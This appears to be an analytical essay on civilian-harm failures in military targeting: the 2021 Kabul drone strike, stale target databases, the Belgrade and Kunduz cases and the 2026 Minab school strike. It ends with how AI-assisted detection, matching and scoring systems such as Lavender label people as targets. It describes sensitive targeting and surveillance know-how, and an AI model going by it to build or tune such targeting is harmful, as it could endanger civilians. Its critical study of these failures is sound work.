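Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led the official review and interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved, according to his report, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021). He found no violation of law and no criminal negligence, and blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", as quoted in Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. The bag handed over that morning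 was a computer bag, and ISIS-K had used one in the airport attack. Said told reporters that this "wasn't lost on people", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

According to Janes, Said told reporters that the failure probably lay in connecting the intelligence to a specific house and a specific car. He did not fault the intelligence itself. The 60 reports were good evidence that someone was planning an attack, but much weaker evidence that Ahmadi was. The full review is classified, so outsiders can't check how the cell made that connection.

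Just before the strike, the cell reported two adult men, one in the car and one beside it. When it reviewed the footage after hearing of civilian casualties, it found "a few partially obscured forms" moving in the compound. Said's review found that a child had been visible on video minutes before the strike, though according to The Washington Times (2021), he thought analysts could easily have missed the child. The camera had therefore recorded at least one child whom the cell did not report. Others may have been hidden by walls or a roof.

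Analysts raised possible civilian deaths within minutes and concluded within three hours that at least three children were dead, according to Truthout, which cited documents obtained by The New York Times. The official position took weeks to change. On 10 September the newspaper published a visual investigation that found the dead were civilians (Human Rights Watch, 2021). McKenzie acknowledged the mistake a week later.

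### Pattern of life

McKenzie said this was "not a rushed strike", since the team had followed the car for eight hours. In the same briefing he said there had been no time to develop a pattern of life. Both statements can be true, because even eight hours, a long time to follow a car, covers only one working day of a person's life.

Building a pattern of life usually takes days or weeks of noting when people come and go, who visits and where they sleep. It can help a force find a suspect, as in Anbar, but it can also show when children are around and what an ordinary day looks like. A week of watching Ahmadi might have shown an office worker making his usual rounds. The strike cell had only one day, so it could compare his stops only with reports about terrorists.

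A pattern of life describes mainly what people do outdoors, and it can go out of date overnight if relatives fleeing the fighting move in. An unusual day may have an innocent explanation, such as a wedding or, in Kabul that August, an evacuation.

### When more watching helps

A strong argument for persistent surveillance is that it gives crews time to wait until a street is empty and commanders time to change their minds. A fast jet may have only minutes over a target before it runs short of fuel, while a Reaper drone can stay for most of a day without risking its crew. Armed forces sometimes call off strikes when civilians come into view, and the Israeli military has published videos of such cases. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens, because armed forces choose which videos to release. But a crew that can see a child and wait is better able to spare that child than an artillery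 unit firing at a map reference.

Even in Kabul, the surveillance had some benefits. To limit the harm, the cell waited until the car was parked and used a single missile set to explode inside it. The recorded footage later helped expose the mistake.

Further surveillance adds useful knowledge when it could reveal something that would change the decision. Filming a house overnight reveals little about who is asleep inside, but filming it until morning may show a family coming out. A second drone helps if it can see behind a wall that blocks the first drone's view, but it adds little if both film the same side of a car.

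When each new observation fits the innocent explanation as well as the threatening one, more surveillance mainly makes observers more confident. A bomber might load jugs into a car, collect a passenger and stop at an office, but so might an aid worker. A day of such observations should barely have changed anyone's estimate of whether Ahmadi was a threat, but people who already suspected him could see each stop as more evidence. McKenzie also said that limited resources had kept the command from tracking anyone else as closely, so following the wrong Corolla left less surveillance for any real attacker.

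A different kind of information might have helped more, such as the name of the organisation in the compound where the men unloaded the jugs. Knowing that it was an aid office would have made the bags and jugs much easier to explain, though it would not have proved the driver innocent. That would have been hard to check quickly, with no intelligence from the ground and another attack expected at any moment. Said acknowledged that there was too little time to reach sound conclusions, according to JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021). For similar situations, he recommended guarding against confirmation bias, sharing more of the overall picture during an operation, and reviewing how strike teams check for civilians, but he did not call for more drones.

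## Target databases and the ageing of records

The strike cell in Kabul had a few hours to work out what a compound was used for. When a force plans its targets in advance, someone has usually already recorded a site's use in a database, perhaps years earlier. Staff who consult the entry have to decide how far to trust it.

### From a place to a record

The Joint Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), an instruction for US forces that later rules may have changed, calls a whole site, such as a naval base, an "installation". A building or structure on the site with a function of its own is a "facility", and staff put forward facilities as targets. If a building on a base changes function, its description will be wrong even though the description of the base may still be broadly right.

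A simplified record for the hypothetical warehouse might look like this:

| Field | Invented entry | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique number for the site | Two records may describe the same place |
| Category | Storage building | The category may be too broad to be useful |
| Coordinates | A latitude and longitude | They may mark the building next door |
| Function | Munitions storage | The army may have moved out |
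| Last review | March 2019 | The reviewer may have checked only part of the entry |
| No-strike list | No match | A protected place is missing if nobody entered it |

Staff fill in such a record in stages. Basic development identifies the target as one distinct thing and establishes what it does. Intermediate development adds enough detail to vet the target and put it on a target list, and advanced development adds what planners need for an effective strike. In the 2016 instruction, the intermediate stage ended with vetting, but the 2018 manual treats vetting as optional. The Joint Staff calls the process continuous, so work on the record is supposed to go on after the advanced stage.

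### Authoritative, true and current

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) manages the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), where the United States keeps these records. Each facility record has a "responsible producer", an organisation with recognised expertise in that kind of site. Only accounts with the producer's code can create, change or delete the core intelligence in the record. Anyone else who notices a mistake is supposed to send the producer a data change request. Targeting staff can write directly in certain other fields, and they own the records they create for individuals or equipment.

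A record is authoritative when the organisation has given its producer the right to write it and tells everyone else to rely on it. It is true if it matches the place, and current if somebody has checked it recently enough for its purpose. An authoritative record of a bridge may go unchecked for twenty years and still be true, because bridges are rarely converted to other uses. If an analyst misreads yesterday's satellite image, the resulting record is current but false. A true observation may also have no authority. The analyst's remark about the Minab school, for example, was stored in a tool with no link to the official database.

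There are good reasons to limit who can edit a target database. If anyone could change a set of coordinates, the planner and the pilot might end up with different ones, and a careless change would soon reach every connected system. But with this limit, corrections have to wait for an office that may be responsible for thousands of other records. People later in the targeting process may also assume that an official entry has been checked recently.

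### MIDB and its delayed successor

MIDB dates from the 1980s, according to *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times. *Defense Intelligence* (2020), a US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress, concluded that the database was "unable to meet current needs". Staff had to update records largely by hand. The database could not hold all the information that forces needed and left out areas such as cyberspace. Hundreds of other military systems were connected to it, including the Joint Targeting Toolbox, so an old entry could reach many users.

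In 2018, DIA began developing the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS) to replace MIDB. According to Route Fifty's *DIA preps for next-gen data environment* (2019), the agency wanted to move from manual entry on scattered servers to a largely automated system in the cloud. MARS was to take in far more data, including publicly available information, detect anomalies and track force movements. DIA planned five modules and released a basic version of the first, on infrastructure, in May 2020. Meanwhile, it planned no significant upgrade of MIDB, so any delay to MARS would prolong the use of a system widely considered inadequate.

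GAO also found risks in the new design. Under the old rules only certain organisations could update records in a given field, whereas DIA wanted to let anyone in defence intelligence add to or change records in MARS. Opening up the records should speed up corrections, but it also makes new errors easier to introduce, and the auditors could not tell how DIA would check all the changes promptly. They also judged the technology of the time too immature to validate the automated parts in a way that analysts could understand. The connected systems would need work too, and an early estimate put the cost of modernising just three targeting systems to use everything MARS offered at $155 million.

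The head of the MARS programme expected it to be fully operational in early 2026, with MIDB retiring afterwards, according to Defense Daily's *DIA’s New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability*. But Bloomberg reported that by June 2026 both systems were still in use and the full move to MARS was years behind schedule.

### The April 2026 doctrine

Bloomberg's reporters reviewed the unpublished targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. It reportedly still describes MIDB as authoritative and as the national database for all target lists and no-strike lists. Both kinds of list therefore depend on the same ageing system.

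The doctrine also acknowledges that "no single interoperable solution has emerged" for the many systems involved in targeting, and tells staff not to rely on local databases. That is sensible advice if the local copy is out of date, but bad advice if the local copy contains a correction that has not reached MIDB.

Vetting is the step at which someone would be most likely to compare an old description of a target with a new image, but it reportedly remains an "optional process", which the commander may start once the target list is ready. Former senior intelligence officials told Bloomberg that vetting includes reviewing any new imagery and any disagreements over what a target is. One of them called it "unthinkable" to skip vetting for attacks planned for the first day of a campaign, so professional habit may be stricter than the written rule.

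### Why low-priority places age most

In the mid-2010s, some US targeting data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old, a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg. The United States had little experience of fighting there and had given many of the locations low priority. Intelligence staff worked double shifts and weekends to update the records by hand. In 2017, as relations with North Korea deteriorated, intelligence agencies began updating several thousand outdated targets there, using new satellite images and other intelligence. Updating the critical information alone took more than a year.

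Analysts spend their time on the places that seem most dangerous, so changes elsewhere can go unnoticed. If nobody uses the record of a neglected site, the error remains undiscovered. Buildings are also easy to neglect because they don't move. A mobile missile launcher's position from last month is obviously useless, but the coordinates of a barracks remain correct even after the soldiers have left.

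*Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (Harici, 2026) relays a July 2026 CNN report that analysts preparing for the war with Iran could not update every record in time. They started with mobile targets and sites that threatened US forces. Fixed facilities had lower priority, so some records, including the one for the site beside the Minab school, held information more than ten years old. Both MIDB and MARS flagged records that needed updating. The analysts' order of work is defensible because an overlooked launcher could kill people within hours, but it becomes dangerous when a site with low priority for review is still listed for an early strike.

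The neglect is an old problem. *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures* (Hess, 2000) reported that in March 1999 the CIA's director, George Tenet, wrote a secret paper naming the state of the intelligence databases as a leading concern. He wanted staff to keep them ready for the military's everyday use instead of waiting for a major crisis to update them. That July, in the CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), Tenet told Congress that database work was "often the first activity curtailed when resources are tight". He blamed managers' use of resources more than any overall shortage, saying they had moved people from basic upkeep to current operations for too long.

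### How quickly records could go wrong: an invented example

Suppose a force has 1,000 target records, all correct when staff last reviewed them, and 2 per cent of the sites change use each year. These numbers are invented. After one year without revision, 98 per cent of the records are still correct, and after two years about 96 per cent are. After seven years, the share is about 87 per cent (0.98 to the seventh power), so each record has about a 13 per cent chance of being wrong, and about 130 of the 1,000 are likely to be wrong.

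If r is the share of sites that change each year and t is the number of years since the last review, the chance that a record is wrong is 1 − (1 − r)^t. The result depends heavily on r, as these rounded figures show:

| Years since review | Wrong per 1,000 if 0.5% change a year | If 2% change | If 5% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20 | 50 |
| 7 | 34 | 130 | 300 |
| 10 | 49 | 180 | 400 |
| 20 | 95 | 330 | 640 |

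The formula assumes that every site is equally likely to change and that none changes back. Real changes probably come in clusters, as when an army reorganises and gives up a dozen bases at once. A site with a wrong record may also still be military. A depot that switches from rockets to tank parts, for example, may well remain a lawful target. If one change in ten turned a military site into a civilian one, then after seven years about 13 of the 1,000 records would describe a civilian place as a target.

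A force could estimate its own error rate by re-examining a random sample of a hundred old records and counting the mistakes. This would take far less time than the North Korean update, and a commander would then know roughly how much risk comes with an unreviewed list.

### Belgrade, 1999

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency, about 300 metres away. The official account comes from Tenet and from the deputy defense secretary's testimony, *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* (Hamre, 1999).

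The CIA had the target agency's street address but needed coordinates. Its staff consulted three maps, but none marked the building. An intelligence officer estimated the position with a land navigation technique that gives only an approximate location, and settled on a building that was actually the embassy. CIA staff reviewed the proposal at three meetings without discussing how he had found the location. The file sent to the military didn't warn that the location was approximate, so the reviewers assumed it was accurate. Hamre said senior officers would have questioned it if the file had described the method.

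Staff then searched several databases for embassies and other protected places nearby. The Chinese embassy had moved in 1996, but every database that listed it still had the old site, some four miles away. The collateral damage estimate therefore listed nothing sensitive in the area. American officials had visited the new embassy, and a 1997 intelligence report contained its correct address, but nobody entered it in the databases because the embassy was incidental to the report's subject. Tenet explained that the databases existed "to catalog targets not non-targets", and that foreign embassies got little attention because nobody meant to attack them.

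The reviewers at the military's European headquarters and on the Joint Staff did consult a database, but they only compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those an analyst had entered for the same target. The two sets matched because both came from the same mistake. A second source is a useful check only if it has a different origin, and Tenet acknowledged that the process here was circular.

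One intelligence officer, who had learned of the proposal by chance, remembered that the procurement agency was a block away from the proposed target. He called the task force in Naples three days before the attack. He later found information that supported his doubts, but left for a training course before he could pass it on. When he called again on 7 May, the aircraft was already on its way. The people he spoke to thought he meant that the building was still a legitimate target connected with the agency. His concern never reached a senior manager who might have stopped the strike.

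China did not accept this explanation, and Time's *How Spooks Botched Belgrade Bombing* called it "a little well, goofy". The account comes from the organisations that made the mistake, but it is unflattering to them and specific about who failed to check what. Hamre said that, of more than 900 targets attacked in the campaign, this was the only one that staff had placed in the wrong building. He counted three other cases in which people had mistakenly identified the wrong target, and had not yet found the cause of 14 more cases of unintended damage. Errors of this kind seem to have been rare, though his review was not yet finished.

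Afterwards the agencies agreed to report whenever a foreign embassy moved, and to ask other governments where their buildings were. Hamre suggested that each target folder include how the target had been located. He thought a no-strike list was a sound idea, but that the system was inadequate because it relied on databases that staff did not keep up to date.

### Kunduz, 2015

The hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, was attacked even though its record was correct, so better upkeep would not have saved it. On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired for half an hour at the trauma centre, which belonged to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (Doctors Without Borders). U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) put the number of dead at 30. Doctors Without Borders (2016) later gave a total of 42, including 14 of its staff.

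The hospital had been on the US no-strike list since 28 October 2014. After the Taliban seized the city in late September 2015, MSF sent its coordinates to several headquarters, and at least 35 people received them by email. According to the investigation, the knowledge failed to reach the crew, or failed to affect what they did, at several points:

1. In planning, the no-strike list was "available but not considered". The procedure for approving operations did not require anyone to consult it.
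2. The gunship took off 69 minutes early to help troops under fire, without the usual briefing and documents. Headquarters emailed the hospital's location to an officer on the aircraft but did not confirm that he had it. One of the aircraft's communications systems failed on the way, and he did not receive the file before the attack.
3. The crew received coordinates for the intended target, an Afghan government compound, but these pointed to the middle of a field. They looked around for something that fitted and chose a large compound about 300 metres away, which was the hospital. They did not compare its position with the no-strike list or ask headquarters to do so.
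4. One minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to an operations centre. Its headquarters already knew where the hospital was, but staff at the centre did not acknowledge the message, and nobody made the comparison in time.

When the aircraft moved to a position where its sensors were more accurate, a crew member re-entered the coordinates and saw a different set of buildings, which was the right compound. The crew asked for a description, and the ground force passed on its Afghan partners' description of a walled compound with several buildings and an arched gate. The hospital seemed to match, so the crew went back to it. The American ground commander could not see either place and had not told the crew that the description was second-hand.

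MSF began telephoning American officials eleven minutes into the attack. The headquarters took almost twenty minutes to realise that its own aircraft was firing on the hospital.

Missing data was only part of the failure. The crew had watched the compound for 68 minutes without seeing a hostile act, and the investigators concluded that the strike broke the rules of engagement. If the commanders had followed those rules, the hospital would probably have survived even without a no-strike list on the aircraft. The investigators also noted that the roof had MSF flags but no red cross or red crescent, either of which might have warned the crew.

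U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM) acknowledged in its *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* that the hospital's location was correctly recorded on the no-strike list and that the crew had no ready access to the list. CENTCOM (2016) announced that the military has since loaded the no-strike database onto aircraft before takeoff, so that crews depend less on messages sent in flight. This directly addresses the problem of the email that never arrived. But a crew still has to look up the building it is targeting, and the copy on the aircraft starts to age as soon as it is loaded.

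## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The official record of the site was out of date, even though at least one American analyst had noticed the change years before. The failure differed from those in Belgrade, where the databases had the wrong address for an embassy, and Kunduz, where a correct record never reached the crew.

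The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump at first blamed Iran. But a preliminary military inquiry found that American forces had hit the school because of a targeting mistake, people familiar with its findings told The New York Times (2026). A video that the newspaper verified shows a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the naval base beside the school, and neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. Human Rights Watch (2026) judged that highly accurate guided weapons had hit the site, not stray ones. UN experts later concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The attackers therefore probably hit the building they aimed at but were wrong about what it was.

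### From naval base to school

In satellite images from 2013, the future school shares a compound with a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2016 a fence separated the two and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News. But *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), by Washington Post reporters in The Philadelphia Inquirer, dates the wall to 2015 and the new entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a September Bloomberg investigation in the Los Angeles Times.

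In the Joint Staff's terms, the installation was still a naval base, but one facility on it had become a school.

In 2019, an analyst examining possible targets in Iran noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official targeting database. Staff reviewed the same building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database. Bloomberg attributed this account to people familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry in a June article in the Los Angeles Times. Accounts differ on how clear the analyst's note was. Some of Bloomberg's sources said it described changes at the site, while a US official told the Associated Press (AP) that the analyst had identified the building as a school, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*.

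In early 2026 the building was still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility. One person told the Post that the approved target was a "factory", while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. Planners added hundreds of locations to the target set in the last weeks before the war, and it is unclear whether the school was among them. A former senior defence official thought the school had probably been on a list for much longer.

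### The morning of the strike

The bombing of Tehran began at about 9:40 on a Saturday, a school day in Iran, when hundreds of pupils were probably in the Minab school. Teachers called parents to collect their children, and at 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing.

The provincial governor put the strike at 10:45, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). Several witnesses put it about half an hour later. According to Airwars (2026), a London group that documents civilian harm, a teacher named Fooziyeh Zakeri recalled standing in the yard with her preschoolers at around 11:16 when the first missile hit the school steps. A father told the Post that he arrived at about 11:20 and was waiting at the front door for his two young sons when the attack began. The first reports on social media appeared shortly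 after 11:30, which fits the later time better.

According to Zakeri, a second missile followed within a minute. A Red Crescent doctor said it hit the prayer room, where staff had taken pupils for protection. Bloomberg's sources counted two Tomahawks, Iran's education ministry reported three missiles, and AP could not establish the number.

Some of the pupils were children of Guard officers, and the school belonged to a network that serves families with ties to the Guard. Neither fact made the school a military objective, because teaching officers' children doesn't by itself contribute to military action. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth alleged in March that Iran was firing missiles from schools, but when the Post asked about the claim, his office only referred reporters to his remarks.

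### Counting the dead

Published tolls range from 156 to more than 180. CNN's version of the Iranian state media figures comes from Aydogan's (2026) summary of a July report by the network.

| Who counted | Total killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, as quoted by AP (The Philadelphia Inquirer) | 168 | Most |
| Iranian state media, as quoted by CNN (Aydogan) | 182 | 168 |
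| Iranian officials, March (The New York Times) | At least 175 | Most |
| Minab's prosecutor, April (Airwars) | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Airwars, updated October (Airwars) | At least 157 | 123 |

The number 168 appears both as the total and as the number of children. It was probably the total, because the prosecutor later revised the total from 168 to 156. The revision is fairly credible because it came from an Iranian official and lowered a toll that state media had already publicised. The national football team still wore "#168" pins when it arrived at the World Cup after the revision.

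Airwars has the best-documented death count. Its researchers identified all 157 people in it by name and looked for sources other than the Iranian government. The 123 children among them were all 13 or younger. The group gives 168 deaths as the upper limit.

### An old description of the building

Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that the strike resulted from small decisions that added up. Most of what the public knows about those decisions comes from anonymous officials. The satellite images, which don't depend on the officials' accounts, show that the building had visibly changed long before the war.

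Officers at Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters that ran the war, created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the DIA, according to people who spoke to The New York Times. The agency's "target coding" labelled the school building a military target. Intelligence staff are supposed to check old data against current satellite imagery, and in March investigators did not yet know why nobody had. Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the agency, which had focused on Iranian missiles, China and North Korea.

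The Times also reported that targeting staff had used seven-year-old imagery, according to the Los Angeles Times. If so, the imagery dated from about 2019 and may already have shown a school, since the playground was visible in 2018. Newer imagery would have helped only if someone had used it to check what the building was for, and several later reviewers had failed to correct the record.

The strike would almost certainly not have happened if the building had been recorded as a school. Staff would then have taken it off the target list, according to military experts cited in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). The information was easy to get, since Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

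### Unconnected systems

At least two of the systems analysts use to record remarks about imagery have historically had no connection to the official database, people familiar with them told Bloomberg. CNN's sources and the US official who spoke to AP also said that the finding about Minab never reached the people who needed it. All of these sources are anonymous, but they gave three news organisations broadly the same account.

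Whether a working link would have saved the school depends on what the analyst wrote. If the analyst wrote "school", someone would very probably have stopped the strike had the word appeared beside the target record. A vaguer note about new walls would have helped only if another person had the time and authority to follow it up. A person familiar with the process told the Post that responsibility for the record probably lay with either Centcom's intelligence staff or the DIA.

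### Warnings set aside for speed

Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that three people told CNN senior commanders bypassed the databases' warnings about old records and approved the strikes. Two of them gave "expediency" as the reason and said the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. Bloomberg's sources likewise described an order for an overwhelming attack that shortened the time for finalising targets. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

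Planners had a military reason to hurry, because they wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before Iran could respond. But the United States chose the day the war began, unlike the strike cell in Kabul, which was expecting an attack at any moment. It could have opened the war with fewer targets, or left out fixed sites with old records until somebody had checked them.

If commanders had held back every site with a warning, the school would have survived the first day. Whether it was struck later would have depended on how well someone reviewed the site. The warning concerned only the age of the record, with no indication of a school, and many other records were just as old. According to the Los Angeles Times, Centcom also vetted targets before the war. If that vetting covered Minab, at least one more check failed to catch the error.

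### Cuts in civilian-protection staff

Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams before the war. Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one, though it later refilled a few posts. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said no one on the team had reviewed the Minab site, which they attributed to both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews had become routine in recent years but were never required.

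Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, is one of the few named sources. He told AP that the cuts stopped the office's work on updating no-strike lists, which staff already knew were out of date.

Bloomberg's sources were unsure whether a review would have raised doubts about the site. I think a review fairly likely would have, because these specialists map the civilians and civilian buildings around a target, and so look for schools. But ten people could not have examined more than 1,000 targets closely in a few days, and restoring the posts would not have helped if commanders had still excluded the team from planning.

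### What staff expected of Maven

Staff entered the site and its wrong classification into the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for planning and coordinating operations. The site became one of the recommended targets for the first day. People involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. They also said that some Centcom personnel relied too heavily on its AI and, for reasons that are unclear, expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence.

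Automation bias usually means accepting a machine's wrong output, but here some staff apparently took the absence of a warning as a sign that the data was sound. Like a report of "no civilians observed", the lack of a warning meant little if Maven was not checking for old records.

Correcting this belief alone would probably not have prevented the strike. Staff who knew that Maven made no such check would still have had very little time to do it themselves, and their commanders had reportedly set aside existing warnings. A working check inside Maven might have done more. Palantir has since added one that rechecks the underlying intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the check had already caught some anomalies, but it is unknown whether it would have caught this one.

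Each of these changes, except correcting the record, would have given someone another chance to notice the mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three independent checks each had a 50 per cent chance of catching it. The error would get through half the time with one check and one time in eight with all three. But the checks at Minab did not fail independently, because the rush weakened nearly all of them at once. More time would therefore probably have helped more than repairing any single check.

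### Humans or AI

After reports that the US military was using Maven together with Anthropic's language model Claude, many people blamed AI for the strike. In March Albergotti reported that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed human error instead. By their account, the naval compound was a deliberate target, probably from a list that people had compiled over decades, and human reviewers would normally have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. They said people missed signs in the satellite images and public information about the school that AI might well have caught. Officials who spoke to the Times that month also thought new technology was an unlikely cause.

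Six months later, Bloomberg's sources listed over-reliance on AI among the causes. These sources were directly involved in the inquiry, whereas Albergotti's mostly described how targeting normally works. Bloomberg's account therefore deserves more weight on what happened inside Centcom, but its sources are also anonymous, and the full findings remain secret.

Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data. They added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract defines them.

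These claims are mostly compatible. People probably mislabeled the building and then failed to correct the label for years, mostly before Maven became central to American targeting. In the final days before the strike, some staff apparently trusted Maven to find errors it was not built to find. Palantir may be right about its contract and its data, and Centcom's use of its product may still have contributed to the strike. The company's answer leaves open whether anything in the product or the training encouraged that trust.

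The accounts conflict if "not AI" means the software made no difference. According to the Post's sources, Maven suggested targets for the campaign, gave their coordinates and ranked them. It may have helped put the school on the first day's list, though Centcom already wanted to hit the Guard's navy. None of these accounts links Claude to the school's record.

Albergotti's point that AI could have caught the error is plausible, and Palantir's later addition supports it, but it is a weak defence of how Centcom used AI. If software could have compared old and new images, and some staff believed it was already doing something like this, then their misunderstanding of what Maven did was part of the problem. The Belgrade bombing shows that a force can make the same kind of mistake without AI. But preparing 1,000 targets for a single day would have been harder without software like Maven, and a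 shorter list might have left out a fixed, low-priority site.

### An inquiry without a public report

Within a week of the strike, the military had finished the first two stages of its damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. According to Cohen, nobody had ordered this third stage by early July, which Cohen's sources called unprecedented for a strike of such importance. A US official replied that a separate, independent investigation was meant to replace it, but one of the sources said both could have run at the same time.

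An Air Force general from outside Centcom led the investigation and submitted it in April. Centcom then kept it under review. The official told CNN that the failures went back years and needed further examination. Only a handful of officers could see what the general had learned from interviews, which might have helped commanders still choosing targets in Iran avoid similar mistakes. After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon had accepted responsibility and explained its main errors in less than a month.

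In September a UN fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It found that the failure to update the databases and confirm the target "went beyond mere negligence", according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. The mission argued that American forces had been aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. CNN's account of the ignored warnings, if accurate, partly supports that argument, but someone can know that a record is old without knowing that the building is a school. The US State Department rejected the findings.

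In October, Hegseth's advisers told some Pentagon staff that they planned to hold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. As of 22 November, the Pentagon had still not given the causes of the strike, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which relayed reporting by The Atlantic.

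Congress has asked for the report but, as of mid-November, had passed no law requiring it. The House Armed Services Committee's annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft contains similar language. The House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212, but the Senate had not taken up its own, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Negotiators were working on a compromise, and both bills will expire unless Congress passes a final version before 3 January 2027. Democrats, who have pressed hardest for the report, take control of both chambers that day.

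Even if the House provision becomes law, the 30 days would start only when the investigation is complete. In October the Pentagon was still calling the investigation ongoing, although officials said the report had been nearly finished for months.

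## Turning data into suspects and targets

The Minab school stayed on a target list because nobody changed an old label. Analysts and software also produce new labels all the time, such as "vehicle" for a shape in a video or "suspected fighter" for the owner of a phone. This labelling, often called "AI targeting", consists of several different operations, and software that is good at one may be poor at another.

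### Detecting, matching, linking and scoring

Suppose a drone films a pickup truck outside a house, and interception equipment picks up a phone inside.

Detection means finding an object in an image. Software trained on labelled pictures draws a box around a truck and marks it "vehicle", usually with a confidence figure. The label means only that the object looks like the vehicles in those pictures. It doesn't show who owns the truck or what it is for, and the object may not even be a real truck. In a 2020 exercise in North Carolina, American troops used satellite images and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. The exercise counted this as a success, but an enemy could use a similar inflatable as a decoy.

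Matching means deciding that two records concern the same person. Software might connect the phone number to a man called Omar Haddad, or a face at a checkpoint to an old photograph. Israeli intelligence officials have confirmed that Israel uses facial recognition in Gaza, according to Ynet. A correct match identifies someone but doesn't show whether he has done anything. Software can merge the records of two men who share a name, or treat one man as two people because staff spelled his name differently, as they did in Anbar.

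Linking means connecting people. If Haddad's phone called a rocket commander's phone twice last month, the software draws a line between the two men. The line shows only that the phones were in contact. Haddad could be the commander's deputy, his cousin or his dentist.

Scoring means calculating how closely a person's data resemble those of known fighters. Haddad might get 80 out of 100. The score isn't evidence that he did any particular thing. It also doesn't mean there is an 80 per cent chance that he is a fighter, unless someone has checked that about 80 of every 100 people with that score are fighters.

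Mistakes carry over from one operation to the next. If Haddad bought his phone second-hand from a fighter, the system treats the fighter's old calls as Haddad's links, which raise his score. An analyst may then see a suspicious phone, suspicious contacts and a high score, and count them as three pieces of evidence, though all three come from the same second-hand phone.

### How a scoring system works

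An early example is Skynet, a US National Security Agency system that reportedly searched data from Pakistan's mobile phone network for terrorist groups' couriers. According to Nadibaidze and colleagues, the system analysed people's travel and contacts and gave high scores to suspected couriers. They add that these scores were probably only one part of how the United States identified targets.

Much more is public about Lavender, a system the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. The main source is *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call that drew on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. The military disputes much of it, but the officers describe what building such a system involves.

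The developers start by choosing examples of known fighters for the software to learn from. A person who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. A model trained on rescue workers' phone habits will tend to flag other people with the same habits.

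Phone records don't show who belongs to an armed group, so the next step is to find signs that stand in for membership. In a 2021 book that doesn't name Lavender, the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit, suggested several, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. The commander wrote that people choose such signs at first, but the software later finds more on its own. A sign that separated fighters from civilians fairly well in peacetime may work badly once bombing starts, because families who flee also change addresses and lose or share phones.

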